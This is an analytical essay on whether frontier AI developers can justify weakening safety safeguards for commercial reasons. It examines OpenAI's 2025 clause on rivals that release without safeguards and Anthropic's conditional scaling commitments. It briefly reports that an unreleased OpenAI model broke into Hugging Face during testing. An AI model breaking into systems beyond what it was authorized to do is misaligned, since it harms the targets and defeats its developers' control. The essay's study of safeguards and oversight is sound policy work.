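# Can an AI developer justify weakening safeguards on business grounds when keeping them is good business?

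## The argument and the terms it depends on

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, the few companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They compete for customers, investors and staff, while warning that the technology they sell could do serious harm. All three have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the precautions particular capabilities call for. A framework may contain a competitive exception, a provision that lets the developer relax a precaution because rivals lack it. But developers also say that precautions are good for business. If they are right, it is unclear why they would need the exception, since keeping the precautions would already be in their commercial interest.

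### What a safeguard costs and what it earns

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from an AI system. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a dangerous virus, a monitoring team that notices a customer writing phishing emails and closes the account, and a three-week release delay while testers try to trick the model into misbehaving. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, described how Anthropic uses separate AI models to screen what users type and what Claude answers, testers to probe for weaknesses, and investigators to follow up on suspicious use. Those investigators caught North Korean fraudsters using Claude to get IT jobs at American companies.

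Safeguards cost the developer money. A filter that is itself an AI model adds computation to every exchange, and it also makes mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot receives ten million requests a day, 100 of them from people trying to do harm. A filter that catches 95 of those and wrongly blocks one in a thousand of the rest will block about 10,000 harmless requests a day. Fewer than one in a hundred of the blocked requests would be malicious. The others would come from people such as nurses, students and novelists, some of whom will try a rival's product.

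Delay can cost more than either. Anthropic put off the main training run of a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its defenses against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Such runs themselves take weeks or months. Limits on use can also drive customers away. After Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, it warned prospective shareholders that the dispute might lead other buyers to delay or forgo purchases, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

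Good safeguards should also save a developer money by reducing incidents, lawsuits and fines. Cautious buyers may prefer a developer that has them. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed Salesforce toward Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. Good safeguards may also help a developer recruit and keep staff. Regulators' goodwill is another benefit, though its value depends on who governs. Anthropic's emphasis on safety, particularly its support for state regulation, antagonized the Trump administration.

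The business case for a safeguard is the claim that it earns or saves the developer more than it costs. When an AI system does damage, the developer bears part of the loss through liability, fines, lost customers or lost permission to operate. This is the private loss, and it is the only part the business case counts. The rest, the external harm, falls on other people. It could be very large, because a company can lose no more than everything it has, and Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. So a safeguard can be well worth having for the world and still lose the developer money. Whether it pays depends on how likely the harm is and how much of the loss falls on the developer.

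### The argument in steps

The case against using competition as an excuse fits in three lines:

1. A developer can justify weakening a safeguard on business grounds only if keeping it would hurt the business.
2. Keeping this safeguard would not hurt the business.
3. So the developer cannot justify weakening this safeguard on business grounds.

Anyone who accepts the two premises has to accept the conclusion. The first premise is close to a matter of definition, since business grounds are reasons that concern revenue, costs, market share or survival, and if a safeguard damages none of these, there is no business reason to remove it. Nearly all the dispute is about the second premise, and it depends on what "hurt" means. A company can be thriving and still be poorer than it would have been without a particular safeguard, so healthy sales don't show that keeping the safeguard does no harm.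 Showing that requires comparing the company with the safeguard to the same company without it.

The conclusion is also limited to business reasons, so it doesn't oblige the developer to keep the safeguard. The developer might still have good reason to drop a filter that is useless, or one that blocks so much legitimate medical research that dropping it would do more good than harm.

Anthropic has done much to make the middle line sound plausible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company wanted to prove that a developer can "build carefully and succeed commercially", and to get rivals competing over safety, which he calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it explained that in such a race companies have incentives to strengthen their safeguards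 rather than weaken them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this works. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice.

Customers are supposed to have the same effect. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Amodei told Kahn in 2025. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, putting it more bluntly: "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'"

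The commercial record gives some support to the claim that safety is good business, but less than it seems to. In 2025 Anthropic earned $3.1 billion from the interfaces that businesses use to connect AI models to their own software, passing OpenAI's $2.9 billion, according to figures the companies shared with investors. But Kahn attributes the gains largely to Claude being better than its rivals at tasks that businesses cared about, above all writing code. "Safety" also covers two different things. A bank wants a model that follows instructions, seldom invents facts and doesn't leak the bank's secrets. It gets no direct benefit from a filter that blocks strangers' questions about pathogens. Demand for reliability is therefore good evidence that reliability sells, but rather weak evidence about safeguards that protect people who aren't customers.

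Anthropic's leaders have also suggested that safety can hurt the business. In February 2026 Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company was under great commercial pressure and that "all this safety stuff" made it harder (reported in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). In the November essay Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. What the company says about this may depend on its audience. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the prospectus the company filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

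These statements are compatible if the claim is that a careful company can prosper overall, but not if it is that every safeguard pays for itself. The argument depends on the stronger claim being true of whichever safeguard is in question. Slower development, for example, may not pay for itself. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, but a company that slowed down alone might lose that advantage.

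### Three ways to resist it

**Nobody knows the commercial outcome in advance.** A board deciding whether to keep a safeguard has forecasts, which can be badly wrong. Even afterwards, the safeguard's effect is hard to measure. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow for the company. Mowshowitz attributed this to several unpopular models, a strong competing product from OpenAI, customers' objections to data retention and possibly a summer lull. The effect of one filter would be undetectable among so many causes.

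People who dropped a safeguard may have acted reasonably on the evidence they had, even if it turns out to have been profitable. But uncertainty doesn't favor dropping it either. The developer has to weigh the sales it might lose by keeping the safeguard against the losses the safeguard might prevent. Some of that protection seems to work like insurance, with a benefit that can't be seen in years without a disaster. In the 2025 interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei made this comparison for the economy as a whole. He imagined accepting 9% growth instead of 10% and using the difference to insure against AI's risks. A developer that cites uncertainty should therefore still estimate the losses on both sides.

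**A safeguard that is wise over ten years may hurt this quarter's results.** The computing bills and missed launch dates come early, while a reputation for care builds slowly. Public shareholders can make this conflict worse. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models.

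How much weight this deserves depends on whether the company can wait. A start-up about to run out of money can't live on goodwill it expects to have in five years. Anthropic is in a different position. By Mowshowitz's account of the prospectus, it had $131 billion on hand, though it also had vast commitments to buy computing power. Its legal form gives it some room as well. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. Directors with that much protection would struggle to show that they had to please the market this quarter. Ortutay's experts caution that the same structure leaves the company wide leeway to decide what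 benefits society.

**A developer may seek profit only as a means to influence.** It might say that it is weakening a safeguard to stay at the frontier, because a company that falls behind can no longer shape how the technology develops. Amodei holds that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can do more to pull others up. He allows that it also works to some extent from further back, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He has said elsewhere that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company."

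This objection seriously weakens the argument because it does not rest on business grounds at all. A safeguard could leave profits unchanged and still make a developer lose its technical lead, for example by delaying training. But anyone who raises the objection must also argue that this particular safeguard would make the company lose its position, and that the influence saved is worth more than the protection lost. That influence also comes partly from setting an example, so a company that wants rivals to copy its safeguards loses some of it each time it drops one.

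The evidence for the influence is mixed. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. *Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company's finances and mission, replies that pressure from regulators on all the companies at once could explain the resemblance. Dave Karpf, a long-time critic of technology executives' manifestos, doubts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the companies should police themselves at all. He argues that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money", and notes that the company warning about the race is currently winning it. This doesn't refute the appeal to influence, but it does mean that a developer's sincerity can't settle the matter, since staying ahead for the world's sake and staying ahead for revenue call for much the same decisions.

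### Losing money and lowering risk

A developer might weaken a safeguard for a commercial reason, such as that keeping it would lose money, or for a marginal-risk reason, namely that the safeguard no longer lowers total risk. The marginal-risk reason would make sense even for a charity. It depends on the difference between absolute risk, which is the total risk a developer's systems pose regardless of what others do, and marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what other developers' systems already pose.

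In another invented case, a developer's filter blocks one attempt at misuse by each of 90 people in a month. If no other model could help them, the filter prevents 90 harms. If a rival offers an equally capable model without a filter, and 80% of them switch to it and succeed, the filter prevents 18. If they all do, it prevents none. In general, the filter prevents *B* × (1 − *s*) harms, where *B* is the number of blocked attempts and *s* is the share that succeed elsewhere. This number does not depend on how much the filter costs the developer.

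The reasoning applies much better to misuse, where a would-be attacker can try other developers' models, than to accidents. If a developer loses control of its own model, the damage adds to the harm from any accidents at rivals instead of replacing it.

People confuse the commercial reason with the marginal-risk reason because one event can give rise to both. When a rival releases a powerful model with no filter, paying customers who dislike refusals may switch to it, and so may the people the filter was meant to stop. OpenAI's 2025 provision on rivals that release without safeguards and Anthropic's 2026 move from unilateral to conditional commitments both depend on what competitors do, so either could rest on a commercial reason, a marginal-risk reason or both. Sometimes a developer can't do what a safeguard requires, which is different from finding it expensive. Anthropic says it put its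 current protections in place alone at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company", though it gives no figure. It says stricter protections might prove impossible without collective action.

Separating the reasons also shows that a marginal-risk reason is seldom enough by itself to justify removing a safeguard. Even if a filter no longer lowers total risk, the developer has no reason to remove it if it has no net drawback or pays for itself by reassuring buyers. The developer must also point to a drawback, whether in money, speed or service to legitimate users. If that drawback is commercial, the three-line argument applies again.

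### Five questions for any case

Anyone testing the argument on a real decision, whether about a written policy, a product or a fleet of self-driving cars, needs answers to five questions.

1. What did the company change or keep? It may remove a working filter, or withdraw only a promise about future filters and leave today's product as it was.
2. What reason did it give? The public statement may be commercial, may concern marginal risk, or may blur the two.
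3. Who decided? A safeguard that a regulator or a court imposes reveals little about whether the company thought it worth the money.
4. What followed commercially? Sales, fines, contracts and market share all count, over a period long enough for slow effects to appear.
5. What can nobody infer from the outcome? A company that kept a safeguard and prospered might have prospered more without it, and one that dropped a safeguard and suffered may have suffered for other reasons. Nobody observes the same company in the same year making the opposite choice.

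## OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals that release without safeguards

### Where escape clauses came from

The people who first proposed competitive exceptions wanted developers to promise more. In September 2023 METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, urged developers to adopt "responsible scaling policies". A developer would state in advance which capabilities its protections could handle, test its models for more dangerous ones, and stop building or deploying stronger models if the protections fell behind. An obvious risk was that careful developers would slow down while careless ones continued as fast as they could.

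METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* proposed writing some flexibility into the policies. A developer could keep scaling past its own limits if it believed that other companies' scaling posed unacceptably high risks. But it would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe, a requirement presumably meant in part to discourage companies from using the exception. And it would have to keep working with governments toward immediate limits on everyone, including itself.

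Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, called such provisions "escape clauses" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. His sample wording would let a developer stop keeping its commitments when someone who doesn't keep them is close to building more capable models. That wording alone requires no announcement, lobbying or risk estimate, though Karnofsky referred readers to METR for more detailed language. He hoped the situation was not imminent, because the few developers likely to build the next generation of top models had shown interest in such commitments. He also warned against relying on voluntary promises to stop companies from "racing toward large commercial opportunities" in the long run, and wanted regulation to take over.

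Both proposals address cases where less careful developers go ahead, and neither makes an exception for a developer that is merely losing customers because of its safeguards.

### What OpenAI's clause permits

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, covers severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks capabilities in three areas, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it must also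 have them during development.

The clause covers the case where another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reasoning is that this could raise the risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can do about it. OpenAI could then adjust the level of safeguards it requires in the same capability area, so a rival's unguarded biology model would not excuse weaker protection against hacking. The company's announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), sums up four conditions. OpenAI must:

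- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- conclude that severe harm will not become meaningfully more likely overall as a result;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

This is a marginal-risk reason, so OpenAI would have to announce that its conduct adds no meaningful danger. A company would be much more comfortable saying that than admitting that its conduct has become dangerous, as METR's exception requires.

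### Confirming what a rival has done

To confirm the change honestly, OpenAI would need to establish that a rival's model is capable enough to cross the threshold and that its safeguards are weak. OpenAI tests its own models in versions that rarely refuse, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. If a rival offers its model only through an online service, OpenAI can't get such a version. It could still run its usual tests, try to break through the rival's filters, and read any safety report the rival has published. The job is much easier if the rival has released the model's weights because, as Karnofsky noted, anyone who has them may be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse.

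Good evidence would therefore be test results that an outside laboratory could repeat. The framework might allow OpenAI to rely on a rival's boastful launch announcement and the absence of a safety report. But a company can have safeguards without publishing a report on them, and the framework doesn't define "comparable."

The wording would also let OpenAI relax its safeguards on weak grounds. In its announcement, OpenAI promised to confirm that the risk landscape "has actually changed", but the framework requires it to confirm only that a rival has developed or released such a system, which "could" increase risk. A model that stays inside a rival's laboratory gives terrorists no alternative to OpenAI's, and a rival's model that barely crosses the High threshold is a poor substitute for an OpenAI model that falls just short of Critical.

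### Acknowledging the adjustment

Anyone can check whether OpenAI has made a public statement, so this condition depends least on the company's own judgment. But one vague sentence deep in a technical report might satisfy it. OpenAI has set itself no deadline, and it needn't name the rival or list the safeguards it has relaxed. It also reserves the right to redact or summarize its safety disclosures, for example to protect intellectual property.

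OpenAI's safety reporting was already under criticism when the clause appeared. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told them that developers were releasing models well before the documentation they had promised, or without it.

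### Estimating the effect on overall risk

The risk assessment is the hardest condition to meet honestly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year try to use an OpenAI model to plan an attack. The present filter stops 95 of them and a cheaper one would stop 80, so 15 more would get through. If 80% of those 15 could have succeeded with a rival's model anyway, the cheaper filter adds three successful attempts a year. More generally, the addition is

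*A* × (*f*₁ − *f*₂) × (1 − *s*),

where *A* is the number of attempts, *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the shares that the filter blocks before and after the change, and *s* is the share of the newly unblocked attempts that would have succeeded elsewhere.

With *s* at 98%, the addition falls to 0.3 a year. That would be negligible for phishing emails but serious for attacks that could each kill thousands of people. OpenAI gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase. Estimating *s* is also very difficult, because OpenAI can see the requests it blocks but not what the people who made them do next. An assessor who wanted to find no meaningful increase could do so by choosing a high *s*, and few outsiders could prove the choice wrong.

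Even when developers estimate risk sincerely, several small adjustments may each pass the test and together add a lot of risk. Two developers can also use each other as an excuse. If both sell an unfiltered model of equal ability, each can correctly say that restoring its own filter would prevent no attacks, because attackers would use the other's model. But if both restored their filters, they could prevent most of the attacks.

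A rival's lack of safeguards doesn't make accidents with OpenAI's own models less harmful. OpenAI requires some cybersecurity safeguards against the model itself, in case it acts in ways nobody authorized, which is a real possibility. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. If a rival releases a model without safeguards, an honest assessor might approve a weaker filter on users' requests in response, but should almost never approve weaker containment of a model for that reason.

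OpenAI itself assesses whether a competitor's conduct justifies weaker safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse the decision, and its safety committee can review it and demand reports. OpenAI can consult outside experts but doesn't need their agreement. So unless the board intervenes, the person who answers for the company's revenue also makes this judgment.

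Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, doubted that any of these internal bodies would successfully oppose the leadership. The preparedness team would do the underlying work, but whether it still exists is disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, while OpenAI says that it remains.

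### Staying more protective than the rival

OpenAI wrote that it would remain more protective than the rival "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and that it would share information to validate the claim. The best evidence would be results from the same attacks on both companies' systems, which the public could use to judge the claim. OpenAI already publishes such comparisons between its own models. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in a test of attempts to trick a model into helping with hacking, OpenAI's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

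Safeguards differ in kind, though, so companies can't be ranked on a single score for how protective they are. One company may refuse more requests, while another monitors accounts more closely or checks customers' identities. Each could choose the measure on which it leads and call the other reckless. OpenAI has not said who would receive the validating information or who would resolve such a disagreement.

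The promise also sets OpenAI's minimum by its rival's safeguards instead of its own earlier ones. If OpenAI blocks 95% of attacks and the rival 40%, OpenAI could drop to 41% and still be more protective. Only the risk assessment could prevent this. If every careful developer had the same clause, they could all weaken their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful developer. That would still be better than competing with no minimum.

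Stein-Perlman thinks the clause is good on the whole. He doesn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective, but he prefers a public promise with evidence to no promise. He adds that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, if they ever are. That is a fair point, because a company with no permitted way to lower a standard may lower it quietly.

### A route around the conditions

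OpenAI may be able to take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group does its ordinary review of whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". This includes other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence about their safeguards. In this review, OpenAI doesn't have to announce that a rival's conduct affected the decision, or show that its own safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

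OpenAI's ordinary standard is loose. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but, as Stein-Perlman complained, doesn't specify how much assurance would be enough. A developer needs a formal exception only when its ordinary rule would block what it wants to do. If OpenAI can call weaker safeguards sufficient because the world is already more dangerous, it might never have to acknowledge an adjustment.

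### Lost revenue and the missing reason

OpenAI's conditions for using the clause don't mention lost revenue, costs, customers or market share. In the framework's change log, the company says the clause clarifies its focus on marginal risk and is meant partly to reinforce responsible practices across the industry. On a strict reading, OpenAI could not use the clause simply because customers were leaving for a chatbot with fewer refusals.

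The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to show that keeping the safeguard has a drawback, though OpenAI would have no reason to weaken it otherwise. The reason might be public-spirited, such as that the safeguard blocks vaccine researchers, or commercial, such as that it slows the product and uses expensive computing power. The clause lets OpenAI withhold its reason, which would keep outsiders from examining it.

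If the unspoken reason is commercial, OpenAI's marginal-risk argument isn't enough to support it. OpenAI could meet all four conditions in good faith and still make a bad business decision. When an attacker uses OpenAI's model, OpenAI faces the investigation, the headlines and perhaps a lawsuit, even if the attacker could have done the same with a competitor's model. A rival without safeguards can therefore reduce how much harm to others OpenAI's filter prevents, while the filter still protects OpenAI from much of its own loss. The filter might even become more valuable commercially, since a cautious bank has more reason to choose OpenAI when the alternative is visibly careless.

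### The charge of a race to the bottom

The public criticism in April 2025 was harsher than Stein-Perlman's. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats from advanced AI, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a long-time critic of OpenAI, saw the clause as a sign that the company could change any of its safety promises. "What really governs their decisions is competitive pressure—not safety," he said.

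Neither man addresses the four conditions in the remarks quoted, though OpenAI wrote them partly to answer this charge. Their suspicion still has some basis, because a promise that depends on rivals is least reliable when competition is fiercest, and OpenAI itself would decide whether the conditions had been met.

Some of the alarm about the clause came from comparing two different scales. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The older rule, as Karnofsky quoted it, applied to the risk that remained after mitigation. The 2025 High and Critical labels describe what a model can do before safeguards reduce the risk, so releasing a High model with strong safeguards is not necessarily a retreat. The clause is still a concern because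 it allows weaker safeguards on Critical models.

### How other developers' wording treats rivals

A developer can also let rivals' products affect its safeguards by how it defines danger. The extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) show how much can depend on the comparison a developer chooses.

Meta sets its thresholds by the extent to which its AI would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic threat scenario. If a rival's model already enables the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model does not do so uniquely and falls below the critical threshold. The wording could therefore work as an unstated competitive exception, because Meta would have no safeguard requirement to relax and nothing to announce.

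Google DeepMind, by contrast, measures the additional harm for its first threshold on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons against a baseline without generative AI, so a competitor's chatbot can't make Google's model look harmless by comparison. In its 2024 framework, Google said that if a model reached a threshold before the mitigations were ready, it would put further deployment or development on hold or add other protocols. The passage Karnofsky quoted makes no exception for competitors.

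OpenAI uses both approaches. It rates how much a model helps novices in biology against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's recent release can't lower the rating. It considers rivals afterwards, when it decides how much protection a model with that rating needs. This policy is more transparent than Meta's wording, because the model keeps its High label and OpenAI has to disclose any use of the clause. A competitor's carelessness has less influence under Google's baseline than under OpenAI's or Meta's policy.

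### Whether OpenAI has used the clause

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause. The most likely occasion for doing so was Astra's release in September 2026, the first so far of a model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level (for cybersecurity). In *Path to Astra*, the company argued that it had strengthened its safeguards enough to meet the framework's normal standard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, described stronger protections than the previous model had. OpenAI did not appeal to a rival's conduct or acknowledge a lowered requirement in either document.

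The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence of restraint, because OpenAI may not have had a suitable rival to point to. Competitors' models may also have influenced its ordinary judgment about whether safeguards were sufficient.

Legal obligations might also limit the clause's use. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. This framework has no equivalent clause. It commits OpenAI to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and to publishing any material change to the framework, with its justification, within 30 days. METR notes that California's law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Using the rival clause would not release OpenAI from these duties, although the company still has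 considerable freedom to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

OpenAI has not said whether it will keep the clause. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first signs of Astra's abilities, the company announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to bring together safeguards across training and deployment but did not mention rivals that release unsafe systems. OpenAI still applied the existing framework to Astra in September, and at the end of that month it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework" to codify its new practices. It does not seem to have published a replacement since then, so the 2025 clause apparently remains in force.

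## Anthropic's move from unilateral to conditional commitments

Anthropic had an exception to its safeguards for rivals' actions before OpenAI did. In the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the exception applied only in an emergency. By February 2026, the company had made its strictest safeguards for future models depend on what other developers do.

### The exception from 2023 to 2025

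Anthropic built the policy from if-then rules. It defined levels of capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and matched each to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training or releasing it until they were. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On its own, that wording is a unilateral commitment, meaning a promise to keep a safeguard whatever rivals do.

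The exceptions were much less prominent. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes two of them. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example was a "clearly bad actor" whose reckless scaling would soon cause a global catastrophe unless stopped, when AI would help with the defense. A competitor with a laxer filter would fall far short of this. Anthropic would have been dropping its precautions to stop a dangerous actor, a reason that has nothing to do with revenue and little to do with marginal risk.

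In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a far broader footnote, which *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes. If another frontier developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would add little risk. It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. This is a marginal-risk reason, like the one OpenAI adopted six months later. Anthropic kept part of the admission and lobbying that METR had proposed in 2023, but unlike OpenAI later, it did not promise to stay more protective than the rival.

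Anthropic also relaxed one requirement without mentioning rivals. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state or similar power. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a way around the filters was more likely to cause this than a theft. That may well be right, but a developer that can rewrite a standard shortly before having to meet it has less need of a competitive exception.

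### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24. In it, Anthropic removed the language that implied it would pause alone and sorted its safeguards into two columns. One column contains its own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what anyone else does. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

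The difference between Anthropic's own commitments and its recommendations for the industry is clearest for biological and chemical weapons. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, Anthropic unilaterally promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include filters, controls on who can get exemptions from the filters, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. For models that could help well-resourced teams develop new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong, applied to more kinds of use. Under the stricter industry recommendation, developers should make a strong argument that even such teams would be unlikely to defeat the safeguards or steal the model. That would probably require security around level 4 on the RAND research institute's scale, enough to resist theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic's old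 policy presented this kind of security as its own commitment.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its starting point. Under the old policy, it began with demanding safeguards and could weaken them if competitors were lax. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The two policies would often produce the same safeguards if developers could see what their competitors were doing, but they know rather little about each other's unreleased models and internal security. When Anthropic can't tell what a rival is doing, it now leaves out a strict safeguard that the old policy would have kept.

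Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for safety work, which Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it.

### The three competitor scenarios

Anthropic still makes some promises that could delay a model, but they apply only if rivals do something comparable or while Anthropic is ahead. These conditional commitments appear in Appendix A of Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

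Two of the three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's very high threshold for automating AI research. It is reached if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

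**Anthropic is in the lead.** If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. For example, if it were eight months ahead and needed a year to make the argument, it would wait at first, but could go ahead with the argument unfinished once it no longer considered its lead significant.

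Anthropic commits to matching or exceeding its competitors' overall protection, and to delaying until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment does not apply if even one of these competitors cannot show this.

**A competitor has a better safeguard.** If a rival has a significantly better measure, and Anthropic could introduce it at about the rival's cost or less, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so. This is the only scenario that mentions cost, and Anthropic compares its cost with the rival's without asking whether the measure would pay for itself.

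None of these scenarios covers the situation Anthropic fears most, a reckless competitor close behind. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the appendix. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in 2025, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the changes, Karnofsky (2026) calls the appendix an attempt to signal intentions and thinks that both its upsides and its downsides are "pretty low".

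### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

A separate procedure applies if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the ground that its own contribution is small. In that case the Risk Report has to cover four further subjects:

- how Anthropic's present and future models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
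- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- what good comes of keeping its models or advancing the frontier, including for its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy;
- what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a body outside the company's management that appoints some of its directors. If marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

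This is stricter than OpenAI's clause, under which the chief executive decides and the board may intervene, because Anthropic needs the consent of two other bodies and has to say openly that the absolute risk is high. But it is also looser, because Anthropic doesn't have to conclude that the risk of severe harm will not increase, or keep its safeguards better than the worst competitor's. The analysis of benefits could also allow for business grounds. Lost revenue isn't on the list, but a company that regards revenue as a means to its mission could easily count it as a benefit of advancing the frontier.

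A more basic weakness is that Anthropic may rarely have to use the procedure, because it applies only when the company determines that the risk is high. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it said its models were in a "zone of ambiguity" for biological weapons. They passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time it ended. A developer could remain in that zone for years, during which competitors' conduct could influence its decisions without triggering the four analyses or the vote.

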